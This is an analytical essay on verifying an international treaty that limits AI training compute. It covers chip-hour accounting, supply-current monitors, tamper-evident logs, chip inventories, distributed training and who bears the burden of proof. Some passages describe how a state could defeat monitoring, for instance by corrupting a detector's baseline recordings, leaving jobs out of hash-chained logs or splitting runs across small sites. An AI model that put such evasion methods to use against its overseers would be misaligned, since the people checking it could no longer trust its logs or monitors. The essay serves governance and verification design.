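*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit training compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively.

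Other proposals are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four specified a limit on training compute. The thresholds for a ban ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The choice of threshold matters to inspectors because a run of 10^27 FLOP needs a thousand times as much chip time as a run of 10^24.

With the lowest of these limits, a state would have to support the following claim: since the agreement took effect, no training run above 10^24 FLOP has taken place undeclared in its territory or under its control. A state that declared such a run would be admitting a violation, so the difficult case is a run that nobody declared. The claim is true only if four others are:

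- The chips that the state declared did only permitted work.
- The state has no undeclared chips on which it could have carried out such a run.
- Nobody assembled a prohibited run from many small sites.
- No prohibited run took place before the monitoring records began.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way, separating declared uses of AI chips, which inspectors must check, from undeclared uses, which may be in known data centres, in hidden ones or on large scattered collections of chips. It has no separate category for past uses.

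### What the declared chips were doing

Inspectors can get closest to proof with declared chips because they know where those chips are. The simplest evidence that a chip wasn't used for training is that it had no electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from a single point, and inspectors can check that it stays off. But governments will want to keep using AI, so some chips will have to stay on, and the chips that run existing models can also train new ones.

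*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did and when, and inspectors check the entries. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a prohibited training run. This is a material balance for chip-hours, and it starts from firmer figures than the one for Iraqi anthrax because inspectors know how many chips there are and how many hours they could have run.

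Inspectors can check an entry by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. For this they need the operator's model and data, which the operator will not want a rival government to see. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing the checks in a data centre that both sides trust, but acknowledge this would be hard to arrange.

Electricity meters could show how heavily the chips were used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation can be hidden, and that the limit is considerably tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

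The pattern of the electric current may be more informative than the total power. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a model, training one or doing computing unrelated to AI.

Kimpson built a detector using only recordings of the declared work (inference and idling). It compared each new five-second window of current with those recordings and flagged anything that looked different. Because it needed no examples of training, an inspector using it would not have to predict how a state might disguise a run. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

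Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor on recordings from a separate day, in which he had hidden 188 usable episodes of training lasting five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are good results for a method that needs only a sensor on a cable, but the test was small. Kimpson used one chip and one model with 168 million weights, whereas a leading developer would train a model at least a thousand times larger on thousands of chips. All 188 episodes used the same type of disguise, and none of the disguises in the study was designed to fool this detector.

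The false-alarm figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour on declared inference. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but Kimpson calculates that with so short a recording the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

If the rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held for each of one million chips in a data centre, inspectors would receive about 2.7 million alarms a day, too many to investigate individually. They could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run keeps many linked chips busy together, while false alarms on separate chips might occur at unrelated times. Nobody has yet tested this on a cluster.

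Kimpson's monitor detects work that differs from the declaration, whether or not that work is AI training. Its alarm was on almost the whole time during computing unrelated to AI, so an honest operator who changed its software and forgot to tell the inspectors might set it off. The alarm gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but it does not settle what should happen if they cannot find the cause.

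The monitor also depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left a type of declared work out of the recordings, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so an inspector would notice the fault. But with some faulty or corrupted recordings, it missed hidden training without raising alarms during declared work. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the original recordings and test the monitor with training they arrange themselves. He found that a monitor could pass an easy test and still miss better-hidden training.

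Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could eventually provide evidence of compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. But they expect that states could get around the methods based on chips and attached devices until engineers have done much more work on them.

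Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reached a similar conclusion, finding that the methods most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. For example, a meter inside each chip that counted its operations would make compute accounting much easier. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

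Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement that governments need soon, because inspectors with physical access to data centres can often do without the missing technology. This is plausible for checking where chips are and whether they have power, but less convincing for checking what a busy chip is doing, because an inspector standing next to it cannot see whether it is doing training or inference.

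### Why a tamper-proof log can be incomplete

Operators could also keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The usual method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. If an operator rewrites an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The operator could recalculate all the later hashes, but an outsider who had kept a copy of one of them would notice.

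Such a log has integrity, which means that its entries are the ones the operator originally wrote, but it may still be incomplete. If a data centre runs 500 jobs in a month and the operator's software records only 499, an auditor will find every hash in order, because the missing job never entered the chain. The hashes can also be in order when an entry was false from the start.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking the log more carefully cannot solve this problem. The paper concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails, but the same reasoning applies to a data centre. In a given month, the operator might have run only the 499 recorded jobs, or it might also have run a prohibited job and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict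 in both. An auditor who certifies that nothing prohibited took place would therefore be wrong in the second case.

The auditor therefore needs a second record that the operator does not control. UNMOVIC could tell that Iraq had left out its table of growth media because Iraq had given the same table to a UN panel almost four years earlier. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an AI agent's own software kept. That log's chain of hashes exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

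One reliable record of a prohibited training run is enough to refute a state's claim that it carried out none. To support the claim, inspectors need records that would have revealed any such run, wherever it took place.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that could provide a second record for one data centre. The device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, hash all the data that passed through, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator would have to store the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check whether the corresponding data matched the declared work.

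If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. The chance falls to about 27% if it misreports only 0.01%. Detecting a small violation in a large data centre could therefore require many more checks.

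The device would not prevent hidden training inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the operator from sending the results out through the cables, and they assume that somebody is guarding the building against other routes. The device also cannot record what happens in undeclared data centres, which they leave outside the scope of their design.

### Finding undeclared chips

Chips are much easier to account for than anthrax because they do not multiply and most of them pass through a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments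 could halt production if this failed. Scher and Thiergart also think tracking the chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

The chips that already exist are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

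Inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had located the data centres for only about 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for the largest data centres. Under an agreement, inspectors could visit the owners, count their chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Newer chips might also report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

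Even a small gap in an inventory of AI chips could leave enough of them for a large training run. Suppose that, according to sales records, a state acquired one million AI chips, and inspectors find all but 10,000, or 1%. If each missing chip could sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they could perform 4 × 10^18. At that rate, they would take about 58 days to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly Epoch's estimate of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023.

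The chip counts in this example are illustrative. The assumed speed is about 40% of the H100's maximum, which is realistic for an efficient training run on chips of that generation. NVIDIA's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so 10,000 of them could do the same work in under a month. The total of one million chips is modest, about a twentieth of the world total that Epoch counted.

The table uses the same assumed speed to show how the size of the gap that matters depends on the threshold.

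| Training compute | Time that 10,000 chips would need | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins in the treaty draft) | 42 minutes | 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban in the treaty draft) | 2.9 days | About 80 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (roughly GPT-4) | 58 days | About 1,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP (ban in the least strict proposals) | 7.9 years | About 79,000 |

If the ban applied at 10^27 FLOP, a state's failure to account for 1% of its million chips would be little cause for concern. Even if somebody had hidden all 10,000, they would need almost eight years to break the limit. If the ban applied at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but about 80 of the million chips to rule out a violation within a year. Any national inventory is unlikely to be that accurate.

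As with Iraq's anthrax, a gap in the chip count shows only what somebody could have done with the missing chips. Some might have burned out, or a dealer might have sold them abroad. A state could make honest losses easier to prove by keeping its broken chips until inspectors have checked them.

Inspectors could also look for the buildings that house the missing chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. This was one test of one program, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

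Smaller sites look much more ordinary. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only standard air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody was trying to hide them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to find. If a state was hiding its sites, they would not rule out an undetected one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

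Workers might reveal what satellites miss. A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Inspectors could interview many of them about where they had been working. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If nobody reported a huge project, that would be fairly good evidence that none existed, provided people could speak safely. It would be much weaker evidence against a project that needed only 20 people.

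### Runs assembled from many small sites

A developer can split a training run across several sites. In this distributed training, computers at each site process part of the data and regularly exchange their changes to the weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. They would expect anyone trying to break an agreement to use many sites, because a single large one would be easier to find.

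Inspectors therefore cannot ignore every site that is too small to break the limit by itself. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in the chip balance, 16 chips would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one such group poses little danger. But five groups working together could reach it in about a year if the slower connections between them caused little delay.

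The treaty draft allows for this by treating chips connected to work together as a single group, wherever they are, so the five groups would need monitoring. To apply the rule, though, inspectors would have to know that all five existed and were connected. They might learn this from sales records or internet traffic, but 16 chips are a small purchase for a university or company, and the traffic would be one encrypted stream among many.

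The limit of 16 also makes it hard to verify compliance with the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s could pass that threshold in about 18 days, so inspectors could hardly claim to know that no unapproved run of that size had taken place.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can leave each group of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers to its users, but not the much larger volume of data that groups would have to exchange for efficient training. The operator could keep running AI services, and inspectors would not need to see the model or its code.

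This could be strong evidence about sites that inspectors know and can visit, but it would not help with undeclared ones. Engineers also keep finding ways to train with less communication between sites. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, and within that limit they treat scattered collections of chips as part of the search for hidden compute. Nobody has described a reliable way to find a few dozen chips in each of several ordinary buildings.

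### Training before the records began

A sensor installed in June cannot show what a chip did in May. If an agreement takes effect before the monitoring equipment is in place, the state has to account for what its chips did in between. At the speed used in the chip balance, 10,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, so even a short delay could matter. The state could keep its chips switched off until the monitors were working, but this would be expensive and would interrupt services people use.

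Ansari notes that companies that rent out computing power already record how many chips each customer used, for how long, and how much electricity and data they consumed. Because the companies keep these records for billing, not for inspectors, the records are good evidence about the past, as the company files in Baghdad were. But each company's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out data centres that governments and other companies run for themselves.

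A training run that ended before the agreement took effect would not have broken it, but a government could keep the resulting powerful model secret and use it or train it further while others kept to the limits. Scher and colleagues propose limiting any new training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models, but inspectors could apply this limit only to models they knew about.

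A model is also much easier to hide than the chips used to train it. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors cannot rule out such a drive by counting chips. Inspectors in Libya had the same difficulty when they received the bomb drawings, because they could not know whether somebody had kept a copy.

A government that had secretly trained a model and later deleted it would be in much the same position as Iraq after 1991. It could admit to the training run, hand over the records and let inspectors question the engineers. Inspectors might establish how much compute the run had used. But the government could not prove that it had deleted every copy of the model, and its admission would give others a reason to suspect that it had not.

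A state could still make this question less important by letting inspectors monitor all its large data centres. A hidden model needs chips to run, and a government would need a great many for millions of people to use it, so inspectors would have some chance of noticing undeclared use. As with Iraq's old weapons programmes, current monitoring could partly make up for what nobody could establish about the past. It would provide less assurance about a model that a few people could use dangerously with a few chips.

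### How a fixed threshold loses its value

Even a fully verified limit on training compute would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today would take about 7 × 10^24 next year and less than 10^24 within three years. A state could then train it without breaking the ban and truthfully say that no prohibited run had taken place.

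The rate is an average of past progress and may not continue. It also doesn't show sudden changes. The same researchers estimated that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's chatbots), reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors might have no warning of another such change, especially if its discoverers kept it secret.

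An agreement can allow for this by lowering its threshold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, allows that figure to be changed but sets no automatic formula for changing it.

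Lowering the threshold keeps the rule relevant but makes compliance harder to prove. With each threefold reduction, a third as many chips could break the rule in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden compute to fail first as the threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, while inspectors can still monitor known chips one by one.

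Faster chips cause the same difficulty, since a site of a given size can do more computation each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict both training and research into making it more efficient. They think that without such restrictions, home computers would eventually be able to train a dangerous model, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor home computers.

A ban on research would require a state to prove another negative, and research leaves less physical evidence than training does. Researchers can develop an idea on paper or test it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and would have inspectors check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods. Finding such a method would be good evidence that somebody had done the research, but a state could hide a discovery by not using it where inspectors would see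 it.

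## Who should bear the burden of proof in an AI agreement

A state that has kept an AI agreement will sometimes be unable to prove it. The Security Council never settled who should lose if the evidence about Iraq was inconclusive. Governments negotiating an AI agreement could decide this before any state comes under suspicion.

### The argument for putting the burden on the inspected state

The simplest rule would require the inspected state to prove that it has complied, as Colin Powell wanted for Iraq. The argument for this rule runs as follows:

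- The state controls the evidence.
- An innocent state can produce it.
- A guilty state cannot fake it.
- A state that fails to produce it has therefore probably broken the agreement.

The state would bear both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and inspectors would draw an adverse inference from anything it failed to provide. Baker and colleagues note a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate can create a presumption of a violation. They add that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation.

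That presumption is reasonable when a state turns inspectors away from a data centre, because the state chose to do so. When records are missing because a disk failed, which the state did not choose, inspectors can justify the same presumption only if every step of the argument holds.

Iraq's government did not control all the evidence. It may not have known that its own scientists had dumped anthrax at Radwaniyah, and foreign suppliers had records of what Iraq had bought.

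Companies would own much of the evidence about AI training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on what AI negotiators can learn from arms control, proposes national laws requiring laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A government with such laws could probably get records from its companies more easily than Saddam got papers from his scientists. It would have less control if a company rented chips abroad, because the logs would then be in another country. Chip makers would also know what they had sold. Inspectors might own some of the sensors, and there is no reason to make a state produce records that inspectors already have.

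### Whether an innocent state can produce the evidence

Iraq could not document most of its secret destruction, and no demand made in 2002 could create records of what happened in 1991.

An AI agreement can avoid this problem by setting record-keeping rules before the activity takes place. If every large data centre must log its jobs from the day the agreement takes effect, an honest operator will normally have a log to show. A missing log is then evidence of a violation, and that evidence is stronger if honest operators rarely lose their logs.

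Suppose inspectors request 10,000 monthly logs in a year. Ten operators each withhold one log to hide a prohibited run, and honest operators lose one log in 200 by accident. About 60 logs would be missing, only ten of them (17%) because an operator was hiding a violation. If the agreement also required a second copy in another building, so that honest operators lost only one log in 10,000, about 11 would be missing, and the ten withheld logs would make up 91% of them.

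Such a rule cannot help with training done before it existed. Missing logs from that period are no better evidence of guilt than Iraq's missing papers from the summer of 1991 were.

The agreement may also require or allow operators to delete evidence. Inspectors who rerun declared work need the data that went into it, which could include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing the data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so expense is a weak reason to delete it. They suggest keeping such data for perhaps only a few days if inspectors have found no discrepancy, because it could leak. A state that followed this rule would have nothing to show an inspector who became suspicious a month later. The operator could keep a small random sample for longer, which might still reveal a large violation.

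A state may also fairly refuse to hand over some records. South Africa would not name its nuclear suppliers, and inspectors worked around the refusal. Daley notes that the same computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An intelligence agency would want to keep its job logs secret whether or not it had trained a prohibited model, so its refusal to share them is weak evidence that it had trained one.

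Different chips could reduce the need for records. Nautilus interviewed two academics, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They and more than twenty colleagues propose that, for about ten years, manufacturers stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and instead make chips suited only to inference. If these chips worked as intended, a state could let inspectors examine the hardware in its new data centres to show that they were unsuitable for training. It would still have to account for its older chips.

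### Whether a guilty state can fake the evidence

Iraq supported its false account of the warheads at Nibai with a document, and UNSCOM could refute the document only because it had an aerial photograph from the right day.

A data centre operator could leave a prohibited job out of its own log, and the log would still look intact. The operator might also be able to interfere with the inspectors' equipment. In the supply-current study described earlier, Kimpson stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training by adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold.

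If the state bears the whole burden of proof, a guilty government with a complete set of false records may do better than an innocent one that lost its records when a disk failed. Missing records are good evidence of guilt only if the agreement required them in advance and honest operators rarely lose them. Someone other than the operator must have made some of the records for a complete set to be good evidence of innocence.

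### How many alarms a state would have to explain

The weight of the burden also depends on how often inspectors find something that needs explaining. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. A year has 8,760 hours, so at that rate there would be

8,760 / 8.8 ≈ 1,000

false alarms a year for each monitored chip.

This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from a single alarm on a chip that was mostly idle. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 50 to about 5,000 a year.

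Suppose the figure is 1,000 alarms per chip each year and a state can explain 99.9% of them. It would still have about one unexplained alarm per chip each year, or 10,000 in a data centre with 10,000 chips. If each of these counted as a violation, no state could comply. But if inspectors had to prove that an alarm came from training before they could ask about it, the monitor would be useless, because it cannot distinguish training from other undeclared work. Kimpson would have inspectors investigate an alarm as they would an anomaly in a nuclear inspection.

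He also suggests that an agreement could require operators to declare every kind of work they do, so that any undeclared work counts as an anomaly. An accuser would then have to show only that a chip did undeclared work, which is much easier than showing that it trained a model. But an honest operator could break that rule by mistake, so the penalty for undeclared work alone would have to be small.

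### Why access that reassures can also expose

Inspectors could explain more anomalies if they had more access, but states have reasons to refuse it. Daley summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's account of why arms control agreements are so rare. A state wants to see enough of its rival's facilities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the rival knows that the same access could reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no amount of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer mutual restraint.

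The conflict is worst when a state cannot check compliance from outside and has to enter places where permitted and prohibited work go on together. Vaynman and fellow scholar Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from a distance, with biotechnology. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

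Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but an inspector who checks what the chips are doing could also learn how quickly the state could increase its computing power in an emergency, which sites do military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Iraq had a similar worry about UNSCOM, with some justification.

Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Inspectors' equipment should separate the answer they need from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible for AI data centres when the adversary is a state.

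Better technology might not help. A series of harmless-looking reports, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory plans to finish its next model. A state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data that inspectors store today. It may therefore provide less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes the state more worried about spying.

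### Daley on adequate verification

Daley argues that no technical measurement can determine how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

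Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification describes how politicians used real technical uncertainty. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that would make this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed necessarily from the science.

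Negotiators would face similar choices over a limit on training compute. They would have to decide what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. These choices help determine the standard of proof. Engineers can estimate what a given detection method would miss, but governments have to decide whether to accept those gaps.

Daley is right about this, but some settlements are more sensible than others. How much doubt a government should accept depends on what it would lose by being wrong. The agreement he analyses would let both sides keep developing AI as long as they declared large training runs and allowed monitoring. One missed run would do less damage to that agreement than to a ban meant to prevent human extinction. He also concedes that a state would have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected a lead in AI to give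 it a lasting advantage.

### The case for strict demands

Scher and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about access. Under their draft treaty, any member could request an inspection of any place under another member's control to settle a compliance question. The United States and China would each run their own verification, and the treaty's technical body would have to give both countries its information unfiltered.

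They fear that a single missed violation could be catastrophic, and a large enough loss can justify acting on a small probability. Let *p* be the probability that a state is breaking the agreement, *L* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the response would do if it is not. Responding is worthwhile on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if

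*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *C*, a 1% chance of a violation is enough. If the two are equal, the chance has to be above 50%.

This is a good argument for demanding access. An unnecessary inspection takes up an innocent state's time and perhaps exposes some of its secrets, but that harm is small compared with the harm that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. The argument is much weaker for punishment, and weakest for war, because *C* is then very large.

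The formula can justify a response without showing that the state is guilty. A government could have decided in 2003 that a 10% chance of hidden anthrax justified keeping inspectors in Iraq indefinitely, but it would have been wrong to announce that Iraq had anthrax.

Strictness can also discourage the honesty it is meant to encourage. If *L* is large enough, almost any suspicion justifies action, so an honest state will face the same treatment as a dishonest one and gain little by being honest. Iraq's leaders had concluded under sanctions that honesty would gain them little.

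### Three ways to divide the burden

Two hypothetical states each have a data centre of 10,000 chips and no job log for June. The innocent state did nothing prohibited and lost its log when a storage system failed. The guilty state carried out a prohibited run, deleted the log, and says the chips were off for maintenance when the logging system broke.

At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could perform about 10^25 operations in June, ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The table shows what would happen under three rules.

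| Rule | Innocent state with a lost log | Guilty state with a good story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state must prove that it complied | It loses, although it did nothing prohibited. | It wins if its maintenance records are convincing, even if it forged them. |
| The accuser must prove a violation | It is safe. | It is safe unless an accuser has evidence and is willing to use it. |
| The state must produce specified records, and the accuser must prove prohibited training | It has broken the record-keeping rule and faces closer inspection, but nobody can find it guilty of prohibited training. | It has broken the same rule. If power readings show that the chips were busy in June, its story is false and the accuser has the start of a case. |

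Putting the whole burden of proof on the state penalizes honest states that lose records by accident and helps dishonest ones that forge them well. Negotiators might still prefer this rule if honest operators almost never lost records and nobody could fake them, but neither is true yet.

Putting the whole burden of proof on the accuser protects innocent states but gives guilty ones a reason to destroy their logs. It also depends on someone being willing to accuse. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms control treaties. They report that governments have not used their right to demand a special inspection when a great power backed the suspected violator. They would therefore let unusual readings from monitoring equipment trigger an inspection automatically. An accuser may also be unwilling to reveal secret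 sources, as some governments were in the case of Iraq.

The split rule is better than either because it requires each side to provide something it can reasonably be expected to have. Its main weakness is that a guilty state would rather accept a penalty for careless record-keeping than hand over a log that proves a prohibited run. The penalty must therefore outweigh what the state could gain from the missing month, or inspectors must have another record of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing a partial penalty for an ambiguous finding, or the full penalty only some of the time, so that a state cannot achieve a serious violation through several doubtful ones.

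The split rule does little about undeclared sites, because someone has to find a data centre before anyone can demand its June log.

A neutral body, rather than a rival government, could make the case that a state has broken an AI agreement, and a separate panel could decide it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other under 95% of bilateral treaties, while 47% of multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

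### When the verdict is undetermined

A panel that can only find a party compliant or in violation will sometimes have to claim more than it knows. Zhao and colleagues propose three verdicts for claims about companies' AI agents, and their scheme would also suit a treaty. A claim is "supported" if independent records show that the auditor has seen every relevant action and that each one followed the rules. It is "contradicted" if the records prove even one violation, even if other records are missing. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

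In an invented example, a firm says that a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent outside the company in March. The server that recorded approvals lost an hour of its log when the firm moved its data to new storage. One email falls within that hour, so the claim is undecidable for that email. For another email, the log is complete for the relevant period and contains no approval, which contradicts the claim. A missing entry counts against the firm only if the rest of the record is known to be complete.

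Hans Blix's phrase "not assured" meant much the same as "undecidable", but the Council had not agreed what should follow from it. An AI agreement could provide that a state with an undetermined verdict keeps its rights under the agreement but accepts closer monitoring for, say, six months. Without a time limit, the state's rivals could keep it under suspicion for years, as happened to Iraq. Repeated undetermined verdicts should also bring stricter consequences, because otherwise a guilty state would aim for one each time.

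Negotiators could reduce the number of such verdicts by fixing the list of evidence in advance. Zhao and colleagues propose that every claim specify the exact rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. In an AI agreement, a claim might be that no job at a named data centre exceeded 10^24 FLOP between January and March. The operator would supply the job log and the inspectors the power readings, and the agreement would state how closely the two must match. UNMOVIC recognised the value of precise tasks, but by the time it wrote its list, most of the relevant events were twelve years old.

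Any list of required records would soon need updating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. To be fair to states that had kept the records previously required, new requirements should apply only to later activity. Daley would also make anyone demanding more access support the demand with tests under conditions the parties had agreed beforehand. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify the complete ban on nuclear tests, and he thinks similar work for AI would have to go much faster.

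States also need a safe way to correct their declarations, since Iraq's admissions in 1995 made other governments more suspicious. An agreement could let a state correct a false declaration without penalty if it did so before inspectors asked about the subject. This condition is necessary because Iraq tended to amend its story only after someone had confronted it. The immunity need not cover the activity itself, so a state that admitted a prohibited training run might still have to accept restrictions on the resulting model. If these were too harsh, though, the state would not come forward.

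Inspectors can also respond mildly at first to ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues would start by asking for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Inspectors could then check the suspicious site more often, and later ask for more information than usual. To protect the state's secrets, routine tests might reveal only whether it had complied, but in a serious case it might let inspectors read its code. In an emergency, they could ask it to switch off some or all of its chips while they investigated. Daley adds that the other side could suspend the state's access to its markets.

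All this has to be quick, because a prohibited run could be over in three days, while a commission might take weeks to answer a letter. Daley warns that inspectors who detect a run only after the state has trained and copied the model have learned of it too late to warn anyone. In a serious case, it may make sense to request a temporary shutdown first and an explanation afterwards, provided the request does not imply guilt.

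### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the main international commitments on AI made by early December 2026 limits training compute or lets foreign inspectors check how a state uses its chips. The only binding international treaty on AI is a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The convention covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models, the models that a limit on training compute would mainly affect.

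The G7 has a code of conduct for AI developers, and since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a court could at least read such a report later. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither is an inspection body.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither quotation mentions inspection. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that November, expected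 the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

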